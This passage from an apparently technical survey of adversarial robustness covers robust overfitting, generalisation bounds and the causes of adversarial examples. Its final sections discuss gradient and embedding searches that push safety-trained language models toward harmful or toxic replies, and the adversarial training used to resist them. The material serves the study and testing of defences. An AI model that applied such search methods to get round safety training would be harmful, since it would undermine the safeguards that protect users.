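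The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The errors in the "best" column are slightly too low, because the test images were used to choose when to stop. But when Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images instead, a smaller CIFAR-10 network had a PGD error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% at its best point.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES adds a penalty to the clean loss for how far an allowed change to the input can shift the predicted probabilities. Its reported PGD error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, a clear improvement on published results for ordinary adversarial training. But ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3% under the same attack when it was stopped early. When TRADES was trained for longer, its error rose to 50.6%.

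Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights and masking parts of the images, did no better than early stopping. Wider networks had lower PGD error but still overfitted. Only extra data clearly helped. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, combined with early stopping, reduced PGD error to 40.2%. This fits the Gaussian model's prediction that a lack of data limits robustness, but it doesn't explain why error rises late in training.

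### Causes, added data and scale

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the labels. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an allowed change can make them ambiguous. Training still pushes the network towards full confidence in the original label, so the network memorises what is effectively a wrong label. When Dong and colleagues penalised overconfident predictions, robust overfitting largely disappeared on several datasets. This is good evidence that confident memorisation contributes, but other causes may too.

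The gap between the two losses also depends on the budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found much milder robust overfitting at 2/255. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) proves a bound on the generalisation error that grows with both the budget and the number of training steps. The proof covers only convex losses, such as logistic regression, so it is only suggestive for deep networks.

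*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode, and describes early stopping and averaging the weights over training as partial remedies. More data has narrowed the gap considerably. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) puts the accuracy under attack of later CIFAR-10 networks at around 80% on training data and 60% on test data, a gap of 20 points instead of about 50. The leading RobustBench network relied on synthetic images, and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) similarly uses a generative model to produce extra training prompts for language models.

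The effect of scale alone is less clear. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. However, the attacks were random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, none of which searches for the worst change to a particular image, so these figures may be a poor guide to worst-case loss.

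### What complexity bounds guarantee

Learning theory gives an upper bound on the robust gap that needs no test data. The bound depends on how easily a class of networks, such as all networks with a given design and limited weights, can fit noise. To measure this, we assign +1 or −1 to each of the n training examples by tossing a coin, multiply each example's worst-case loss by its sign, and average the results. We then find the highest average that any network in the class can achieve, which favours networks with high losses on the +1 examples and low losses on the −1 examples. The expected value of this maximum over the coin tosses is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, R. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a class with only one network has R = 0, while a class that can produce every pattern of losses has R = 0.5.

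Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply a standard theorem to the worst-case loss. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − p, every network in the class satisfies

worst-case loss on new data ≤ worst-case loss on training data + 2R + 3√(ln(2/p)/(2n))

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.018, so whether the bound is useful depends on R. At R = 0.5, the bound is useless because it allows a gap of 1, and no network can have a larger gap than that.

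For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues calculate R almost exactly. If the ℓ2 length of the weights is at most W, an ℓ∞ attack can add as much as εW√(d/n) to the complexity of the scores. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be √d times their ℓ2 length, so the factor √d appears for the same reason as in the Gaussian model. Limiting that sum instead of the ℓ2 length removes the factor. In their MNIST experiments, a penalty on the sum reduced the robust gap of linear classifiers.

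Deep networks are harder to analyse because the worst change to an input depends on the weights of every layer. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, avoid this difficulty by letting the adversary choose a different change for each path from the input to the output, which a real adversary cannot do. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million such paths. The resulting loss is easier to analyse and never lower than the true worst-case loss, but it can be far higher. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, point out that the excess grows exponentially with depth.

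Mustafa and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both derived bounds for the true worst-case loss of deep networks. The one from Xiao and colleagues is proportional to

(B + ε) × h × √(l ln l) × (M₁ × M₂ × … × M_l)/√n

where B is the largest length of an input, h the largest layer width (counting the input), l the number of layers, and M_j a limit on the size of layer j's weights. Take five layers, CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and 50,000 images, and B = 25. Even if every M is only 1, the expression is about 1,000, leaving out a constant factor. The gap can't exceed 1. Because the expression shrinks with √n, bringing it down to 1 would take a million times as many images. If every M were 2, it would be 32 times larger again.

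The bounds are loose partly because they multiply the greatest possible effect of every layer, and partly because they cover every network in the class at once, including networks that memorise. Dong and colleagues showed that such networks exist by using TRADES to train a CIFAR-10 network to almost 100% training accuracy under PGD on completely random labels, although ordinary adversarial training failed to converge on them. They also found that several proposed complexity measures could not explain the robust gaps of the networks they trained. However, Xiao and colleagues found that networks with larger weights tend to have larger robust gaps, so the bounds may reflect something relevant even when their values are useless. The distributional certificates of Sinha and colleagues contain a similar error term.

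These bounds are also hard to use because they start from the exact worst-case loss on the training data, and PGD gives only a lower bound on that loss. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) instead bounds the error that a particular gradient search will find on new data, given what it found on training data. That error is closer to what researchers measure, but the bound doesn't cover errors that the search misses.

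### A difference between two found losses

Researchers usually measure the robust gap by running one search on both datasets and subtracting. Each result is a lower bound on the worst-case error, but their difference is not a bound on anything. An invented example shows why:

| | Error on training data | Error on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Search A | 18% | 44% | 26 points |
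| Search B | 10% | 48% | 38 points |

The measured gap equals the true gap plus the search's shortfall on training data minus its shortfall on new data, where the shortfall is how far the highest loss found is below the true maximum. Search A falls 2 points short on training data and 6 on new data, so its measured gap is 4 points too small. Search B falls 10 points short on training data and 2 on new data, so its measured gap is 8 points too large. Using the same search on both datasets gives the true gap only if the two shortfalls are equal.

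The effect also appears in real measurements. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) tested an image-and-text model on the classes it was trained on and on new ones. Accuracy under PGD was 27.48% on the training classes and 15.65% on the new classes, a gap of 11.8 points. An attack designed for that model lowered accuracy to 23.62% and 13.66%, which narrowed the gap to 10.0 points. The paper compares classes rather than training and test images, but the gap is calculated the same way.

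Adversarial training can make PGD underestimate worst-case loss by different amounts on training and new images. The weight updates target only the harmful changes to training images that PGD finds, so the ones that remain are disproportionately ones it can't find. New images have not gone through this selection.

Suppose 10% of images in each dataset have a harmful change that PGD misses. Training has removed all the harmful changes that PGD can find near training images, but 40% of new images still have one. If the two kinds of change occur independently, the true error on new data is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. The error measured with PGD is 0% on training data and 40% on new data, a gap of 40 points, while the true errors are 10% and 46%, a gap of 36 points.

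The measured gap can also be too small. PGD tends to miss adversarial examples that lie just inside the budget, so it will underestimate the gap if new images have more of these than training images do. In catastrophic overfitting, the search used in training misses the weakness on both datasets. Rice and colleagues note that a stronger search on the training images exposes it. They distinguish this from robust overfitting, which is a rise in test error under the same search used in training and doesn't show up on training data.

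These biases probably don't explain the largest gaps. AutoAttack lowered the test accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only three points from its published value. For a gap of nearly 50 points to come entirely from these biases, PGD would have to miss adversarial examples for about half of the training images. A difference of two or three points between the gaps of two training methods is much less trustworthy, especially if one method trained against the same search used to measure the gaps.

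Certificates for both datasets would bound the true gap. It is at least the found error on new data minus the certified error on training data, and at most the certified error on new data minus the found error on training data. In the invented example, the highest errors found by the two searches were 18% on training data and 48% on new data. If certificates limited those errors to 25% and 60%, the true gap would be between 48 − 25 = 23 and 60 − 18 = 42 points.

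## Do adversarial examples show a failure of ordinary generalisation?

A CIFAR-10 network can classify 95% of new images correctly and then get all of them wrong after small changes found by gradient ascent. Researchers still dispute why these adversarial examples exist, so it is unclear whether the errors mean that the network only memorised quirks of its training data and the test set failed to reveal it.

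### Fragile patterns that generalise

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin suggested that adversarial examples come from overfitting. In their account, the boundary between two classes extends beyond the region where the data lie and can run very close to it, so a small step out of that region crosses the boundary. If overfitting were the only cause, the harmful changes would carry no useful information about new images.

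Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they do carry such information. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst allowed change to each image, and useful but non-robust if the average is positive only without those changes.

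A feature can predict well and still be fragile. Suppose a faint pattern of +1s and −1s covers the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Images of one class contain the pattern at a strength of 0.01, images of the other class contain its negative, and every value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Multiplying an image by the pattern and averaging gives ±0.01, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25/√3072 ≈ 0.0045. The sign of the result correctly identifies the class for 98.7% of images, including new ones. But changing every value by 0.02 toward the other class's pattern reverses the average score, and accuracy falls to 1.3%.

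To find out whether real networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a random target label for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict that label, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this is about 2 out of 255 brightness levels per value.
4. Store the changed image with the target label.
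5. Train a new network on the stored images and test it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

A picture in the new training set might look like a dog and have the label "ship". In a second version, the target was always the next label in the list, so the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to a wrong answer. A network that learned only from visible content would then get almost every test image wrong. Ilyas and colleagues also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. These are the accuracies on unmodified test images:

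| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks must have learned something from the small changes that also helps classify ordinary photographs. This is hard to explain if the changes only exploit overfitting.

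The reverse experiment removed fragile patterns from the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it by gradient descent until an adversarially trained network represented both images in nearly the same way. The adjusted images kept mainly the features that network used. Ordinary training on them gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Accuracy under PGD was only 4.5% after ordinary training on the original images, and 0.8% after ordinary training on images built from an ordinary network's representations. Because the training method was the same each time, the differences in robustness came from the data.

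### Replies to the feature account

Some visible information might have leaked into the images with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that leakage could account for a small part of the test accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result for the version where each image is labelled as the next class, because learning from the visible content there would lead to wrong answers on the test set.

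A stronger objection is that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say their experiments don't rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

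Other replies question what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are entangled with visible ones from those that are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test of whether the patterns are useful, in which a network must learn good general representations from them alone.

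Whether the patterns are entangled features or artefacts affects how far they generalise. A test set from the same source as the training set contains the same artefacts, so a network that relies on them will do well on it. The 63.3% result therefore shows that the patterns generalise to new CIFAR-10 images, but not that they would help with photographs collected in another way.

### Errors in random noise

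Networks make mistakes on noisy images, which is less surprising than their mistakes on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that, given the mistakes on noisy images, we should expect adversarial examples at about the distances where searches find them.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. The error rate μ is therefore the chance that a Gaussian variable exceeds d/σ standard deviations, which gives

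d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.00003% | 0.50 |

For a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5. If the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, the network could misclassify only about 3 in 10 million noisy copies.

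Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the formula's prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noise. The fit was worst for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

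The fit can be poor for an individual image. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 to one photograph of a panda made an ImageNet network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape gives a larger median distance to an error at the same error rate. The theorem covers only noisy images, so for clean images the argument depends on the measured fit.

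Five networks came close to the theorem's limit, which suggests that they could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. However, PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the networks may be further from the limit than they appear.

The main exception is the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, which resists small adversarial changes but does no better on noisy images. It ignores faint pixel values, so its boundary is far from flat. Ilyas and colleagues also object that the account doesn't explain where the errors in noise come from. They suggest that noise disrupts fragile features more than robust ones, which would make the two accounts compatible.

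### The dimension of a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed an explanation based on how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% probability. For "cat", this set includes photographs of cats, but also a vast number of images that look like random noise to people.

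To sample the set, they start from random noise and use gradient ascent to raise the class probability until it passes 90%. No budget limits the change. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 9, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

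| Images | Participation ratio | Number of input values |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | About 10 | 3,072 |
| Samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | About 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | About 250 | 3,072 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | About 20 | 150,528 |
| Samples from an ordinary ImageNet network | Over 130,000 | 150,528 |

Salvatore and colleagues argue that if a class spreads through almost every direction, any image is probably close to it, so a small change can move a dog into the "cat" set. They call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under AutoAttack had lower ratios, and gradient ascent had to move further from the noise to reach the class. For a few classes in the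 most robust networks, with ratios of about 80 to 140, the samples were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses.

The correlation may come partly from the sampling method. In the least robust networks, gradient ascent reaches the class after changing the noise very little, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The ratio and the distance therefore describe the same search paths, and a high ratio may result from every class being nearby rather than cause it.

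The researchers acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine distance either. They support the link with a simplified model in which each class is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.7. The model therefore reproduces the direction of the effect but doesn't explain how small adversarial changes are.

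The measurements also have gaps. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with masked gradients because sampling them would have taken too much computation. Their second measure of dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives only lower bounds. The distances that gradient ascent travels are upper bounds on the true distance to a class.

None of these three accounts implies that the network does badly on ordinary new images. Patterns that generalise would keep test error low. Errors in noise occur on a different distribution of images, and a test set of photographs contains none of the noise images that fill the network's classes.

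### A second estimate of test error

Inputs found by search can still help to check an ordinary test result. Researchers reuse the same test sets for years and publish the models that score best, so those models may gradually overfit to the test images. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) test for this overfitting by using such inputs to make a second estimate of ordinary test error and comparing it with the usual one.

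Their method leaves misclassified images alone and moves each correctly classified image to a nearby misclassified one, if the search finds one. Counting the resulting errors would greatly exaggerate the ordinary error, so each error gets an importance weight of

1/(1 + n)

where n is the number of other images that the search would move to the same place.

For example, suppose there are ten possible images, all equally likely, and the network gets two of them, A and B, wrong. Its true error is 20%.

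| Original image | After the search | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| C, D, E | A | 1/4 each | 0.75 |
| B | B | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| F | B | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| G, H, I, J | Unchanged, correct | – | 0 |

After the search, the unweighted error is 60%, while the weighted error is 20%, which matches the true error. For random test sets drawn independently of the network, both the ordinary and the weighted estimates average 20%.

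Now suppose the test set is C, D, E, F and G, and developers kept adjusting the network until it got all five right. The ordinary estimate is 0%, but the weighted estimate is (0.75 + 0.5)/5 = 25%, because the search finds errors next to the test images. A large enough difference between the estimates is evidence that the network and the test set are not independent.

The estimate is unbiased even if the search doesn't find the worst case, but a weak search makes overfitting harder to detect.

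The method needs changes that preserve the correct label and produce an image as likely as the original, which rules out most pixel changes found by PGD. Werpachowski and colleagues shifted ImageNet photographs by up to five pixels in each direction and chose the shift that made the network most confidently wrong. With only 120 possible shifts, they could try them all and calculate every importance weight exactly. This approach doesn't suit MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the objects are centred and a shifted image is less likely than the original.

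The first test of the idea used artificial data, a linear classifier and a one-step gradient search. The method reliably flagged the problem across a range of step sizes when the classifier had trained on half of the test data, but not when the test data were independent. The unweighted error after the search varied widely with the step size in both cases, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

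On ImageNet, the method flagged the VGG16 network's training images with 99.9994% confidence. It needed a large share of the 1.27 million training images to do so, and weaker searches failed even with all of them. On the test set, it found no evidence of overfitting (p = 0.96). A combined test of 120 separately trained copies of another network, ResNet50, gave a p-value of 1.

These test-set results are weak evidence that the networks had not overfitted, because the method didn't detect overfitting even on a similarly sized sample of the images used to train the network. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have been too weak.

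### Choosing networks by their disagreements

Search can also be used to predict which networks will generalise to unfamiliar inputs. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) train several networks on the same task with different random seeds. They expect networks that have learned a good rule to behave alike and the others to make different errors.

For each pair of networks N₁ and N₂, they look for the largest disagreement over a chosen range of inputs:

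max over x of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|

The method scores each network by its average largest disagreement with the others, removes the quarter of networks with the highest scores, then recalculates the scores and repeats. It does not need correct answers for the new inputs.

Amir and colleagues calculated the disagreements with an exact verifier, by asking repeatedly whether any input makes two networks differ by at least a given amount. They started with 16 networks that all did well under training conditions:

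| Task | Networks that failed in new conditions | Networks selected | Selected networks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 11 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 4 of 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Controlling internet congestion | 9 of 16 | 1 | 0 |

Amir and colleagues then replaced the verifier with gradient search. In one congestion experiment, a single gradient step matched the verifier on 70 of 120 pairs and underestimated the disagreement on the other 50. The method then kept poor networks under one of three removal rules. In a second congestion experiment, with networks trained on longer episodes, the search matched the verifier on 111 pairs and all three rules worked. They report that, over all their experiments, gradient search mostly led to selecting networks that generalised poorly. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution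 Domains* (2024), a later version of the work, says only that this happened "at times".

An underestimate matters more here than when a tester only wants to show that a network is vulnerable, because a poor network looks reliable and is kept if the search misses its largest disagreements. The comparison may understate how well gradient search can perform, because the searches that Amir and colleagues describe start at the middle of the input range and don't use random restarts. Exact verification was practical because the networks had only two small hidden layers.

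Agreement can also mislead when most networks share a fault. In the valley task, Amir and colleagues ran the method on groups of two good networks and four bad ones. The chance of picking a good network rose from 33% before selection to between 54% and 63% among the survivors, depending on the removal rule. In image classification, separately trained networks often learn the same fragile patterns, so they could agree on the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues use these shared patterns to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

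### What a large rise says about test error

If the test set is independent of the network, finding adversarial examples by search is no reason to raise the estimate of ordinary error.

A network whose error rises more under attack doesn't necessarily make more errors on unmodified images. In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the ordinary network had an error of 4.75% on unmodified images and 100% under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the adversarially trained network had errors of 9.17% and 29.10%. Choosing the network with the lower PGD error would have meant almost twice as many errors on unmodified images. The two measures also diverge in robust overfitting.

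A large rise is more informative about noisy images. If the boundary is roughly flat and the nearest error is 0.5 away, then noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5/2.33 = 0.21 should cause errors 1% of the time. This reasoning doesn't extend to every kind of change. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 55.3% accuracy on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

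It is also a reason to test the network on images from other sources, where the fragile patterns it relies on may be missing or different. Changes that people barely notice can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody has searched for harmful ones. One of Ford and colleagues' ImageNet networks, trained on noisy images, had 57% accuracy on very noisy photographs but only 10% when such photographs were also JPEG-compressed.

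## Can gradient search estimate the worst case of a language model?

A language model reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes a reply one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and turning the scores into probabilities for the next token. A tester can define a loss that is high when the model gives an unwanted reply, then search for the input with the highest loss. The perturbation set here is a set of texts, such as every version of a question with at most 20 tokens added.

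Gradient search measures the worst case much less reliably for language models than for image models, partly because text can't change by a small amount.

### Swapping one token for another

The model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers gives an estimate of how much the loss would change for any replacement token. But replacing a token moves from one embedding to another in a single step, and the gradient at the original embedding may poorly predict the loss at the new one.

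Take an invented model with only two tokens, A and B, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0 and 1. Its inputs are two tokens long, and its loss depends on their sum s:

loss = 2 − s + 14 · ReLU(s − 1.25) − 15 · ReLU(s − 1.5)

A search starts at AB, where s = 1 and the slope is −1.

| Text | s | Loss predicted from AB | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AB or BA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
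| BB | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The gradient points to AA. The slope there is still −1, so every other text appears to have a lower loss and the search stops at AA with a loss of 2. The worst case is a loss of 3, at BB.

Measuring the loss after each swap would help a search that starts at AB, but not one that starts at AA. From AA, swapping either token alone lowers the loss to 1, and only swapping both raises it to 3. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a score is high only when the last two tokens match.

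Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a 20-token text has about 965,000 single-token swaps and almost 5 × 10⁹³ possible versions. One gradient computation predicts how each single-token swap would change the loss. The gradient is therefore still useful for suggesting swaps if the search then checks the real loss, as GRS does for sparse pixel changes.

### Inputs that no text produces

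A search can avoid the jumps by changing the embeddings directly. PGD then works much as it does on pixels. In the example, s can take any value from 0 to 2, and the highest loss is 4, at s = 1.5. Two embeddings of 0.75 would give this value, for example, but no token has that embedding. The search would return a loss of 4 for a model whose worst case over real text is 3.

An embedding search therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case over the larger set of embeddings, but its result can be above or below the worst case over text. A proven maximum over that larger set would be an upper bound for text, but PGD doesn't usually provide such a proof.

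Replacing each embedding with the nearest token and running the model again restores the lower bound. In the example, this gives BB, with a loss of 3. In a real model, the replacement is another large jump, so much of the loss may disappear.

Embedding search is still useful in training because it is far faster than searching over tokens. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* uses it without limiting how far the embeddings can move, so only the number of steps restricts the search.

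### Tests with known answers

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing token searches, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training. With up to 30 tokens to optimise, the searches made the model produce a toxic phrase in at most 8% of trials, so either the model was robust or the searches were weak.

Carlini and colleagues tested search methods on cases whose answers they already knew. For each case, they placed many different texts before a short passage, ran GPT-2 on each combination, and noted an output that appeared only about once in a million runs. These outputs were rare but not harmful. A search passed if it found any text that produced the same output.

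| Search | Pass rate | Pass rate with ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force passes by construction because it was used to find the answers. The other two searches missed most of them, even when they could change ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed. GPT-2 has no safety training, so the failures can't be due to a defence that masks gradients.

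These tests serve the same purpose as exact solvers did for small image networks, but they cover only inputs that brute force can find. A search could pass them all and still miss a harmful text that turns up once in 10¹² tries. Carlini and colleagues treat passing them as a minimum requirement.

Carlini and colleagues also tested chatbots that accept images. PGD on the pixels made every one of these models produce the chosen toxic output in every trial. These failures are real, because the images are valid inputs. They don't prove that some text would have the same effect, since an image may produce internal values that no text does. Carlini and colleagues only conjecture that such text exists.

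### Fixed replies and actual behaviour

A behaviour such as giving dangerous advice covers a huge number of possible replies, and a tester can usually recognise it only once the reply is finished. Searches therefore raise something simpler, such as the probability of one fixed reply. Suppose a tester compares two inputs:

| Input | Probability of the fixed reply | Probability of any harmful reply |
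|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 2% |
| Y | 0.1% | 30% |

The search would choose X, although Y is 15 times as likely to cause harm. If the fixed reply is harmful, its probability is a lower bound on the probability of harm from that input, but the true probability can be much higher. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a test for one exact sentence misses replies that give the same information in a different word order.

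Carlini and colleagues raised the probability of a reply's opening words, which takes less computation. They found that a model which starts with harmful text usually continues with it. But the opening words alone don't give a lower bound, because the rest of the reply may still be harmless. In a few of their trials, the model produced the target phrase and then said that it was joking or that the language was inappropriate. Their automatic check only looked for the phrase, so it counted these trials as successes.

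### The case for simpler objectives

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models could repeat the mistakes made with image classifiers, where many defences looked strong only because the tests were weak. Schwinn and colleagues think searches and certificates both give poor bounds for language models. Automated searches did worse than human testers and often failed even on undefended models, while certificates don't scale to large models.

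The unlimited-budget check used for image classifiers also doesn't work for language models. Even a search allowed to use any text can fail to produce a harmful reply, and the tester can't tell whether the search was too weak or no input would have produced that reply.

Schwinn and colleagues also object to scores that mix resistance to attack with other factors. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, but not every developer trains its models to avoid it, so a bad score may reflect a design choice rather than a successful attack. Researchers also often use other language models to judge whether a reply is harmful, and these judges make mistakes and can change between studies.

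Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring one kind of harm at a time, on open models, with shared benchmarks that other researchers can reproduce. Such a test would leave out much of what people worry about, and they present it as an addition to broader testing. Accepting that limit seems worthwhile for anyone who wants to know how good a search is. The known-answer tests could measure the searches clearly because their targets were exact and harmless.

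### Training prompts and later prompts

Even a good search near the training prompts can miss failures elsewhere. *Closing the Distribution Gap* distinguishes two errors. The training prompts may cover too little of what people write, which contributes to the robust generalisation gap. The search may also miss the worst change near each prompt, which is the search shortfall.

To cover more prompts, its researchers used a text generator that works backwards from a harmful reply to natural-looking prompts that might lead to it. They trained versions of Llama3-8B in different ways and tested them on 100 harmful behaviours. These are the shares of behaviours for which each test produced a harmful reply:

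| Training | Gradient-based token search | Generated prompts | Any of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding search | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Embedding and token search | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and embedding search | 8% | 32% | 36% |

A tester using only the token search would have estimated the second model's failure rate at 4%, but another test found a rate of 88%. Training only on generated prompts left the model vulnerable to other tests, so both parts of the combined method mattered.

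The combined method's advantage may be smaller on other kinds of prompt, because the same type of generator produced both the training prompts and the hardest test. The model's score on a test of willingness to answer harmless questions also fell from 0.66 to 0.46, much as it did with the other forms of adversarial training.

Training on more varied prompts helped. Going from one generated prompt per behaviour to 16 cut failures on generated test prompts from 54% to 22%. Training on more effective prompts also helped. The model failed on 61% of generated test prompts after training on the 16 least effective of 1,000 generated prompts per behaviour, compared with 22% after training on the 16 most effective.

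The paper also proves a bound on how much the worst-case loss can change when generated prompts replace real ones. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M, and the generator's prompts for a given reply differ from real ones by an average of d in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The two worst-case losses then differ by at most 2Md, which is 0.2 when M = 1 and d = 0.1. But d is hard to measure because nobody knows the true distribution of prompts. The theorem also concerns the exact worst-case loss, which the embedding search only estimates.

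### Proofs about a transformer's output

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, prove that some fixed texts "overwhelm" a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This means that the model's next token is the same whatever text, up to a given length, comes between the fixed text and a fixed final token.

The proof requires an upper bound on how far any token's score can move as the free text changes. If the bound is less than half the gap between the top two scores for one example, the top token cannot change. For instance, if the top two scores are 9 and 5 and no score can move by more than 1.5, the top token's score stays at 7.5 or above and every other score stays at 6.5 or below.

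The hardest part is bounding the effect of attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Attention divides a fixed total among the tokens, so if the fixed text is guaranteed a large enough share, the free text can change the scores only slightly. The algorithm returns either "Overwhelmed", which is a proof, or "Inconclusive", which may only mean that its bound was too loose.

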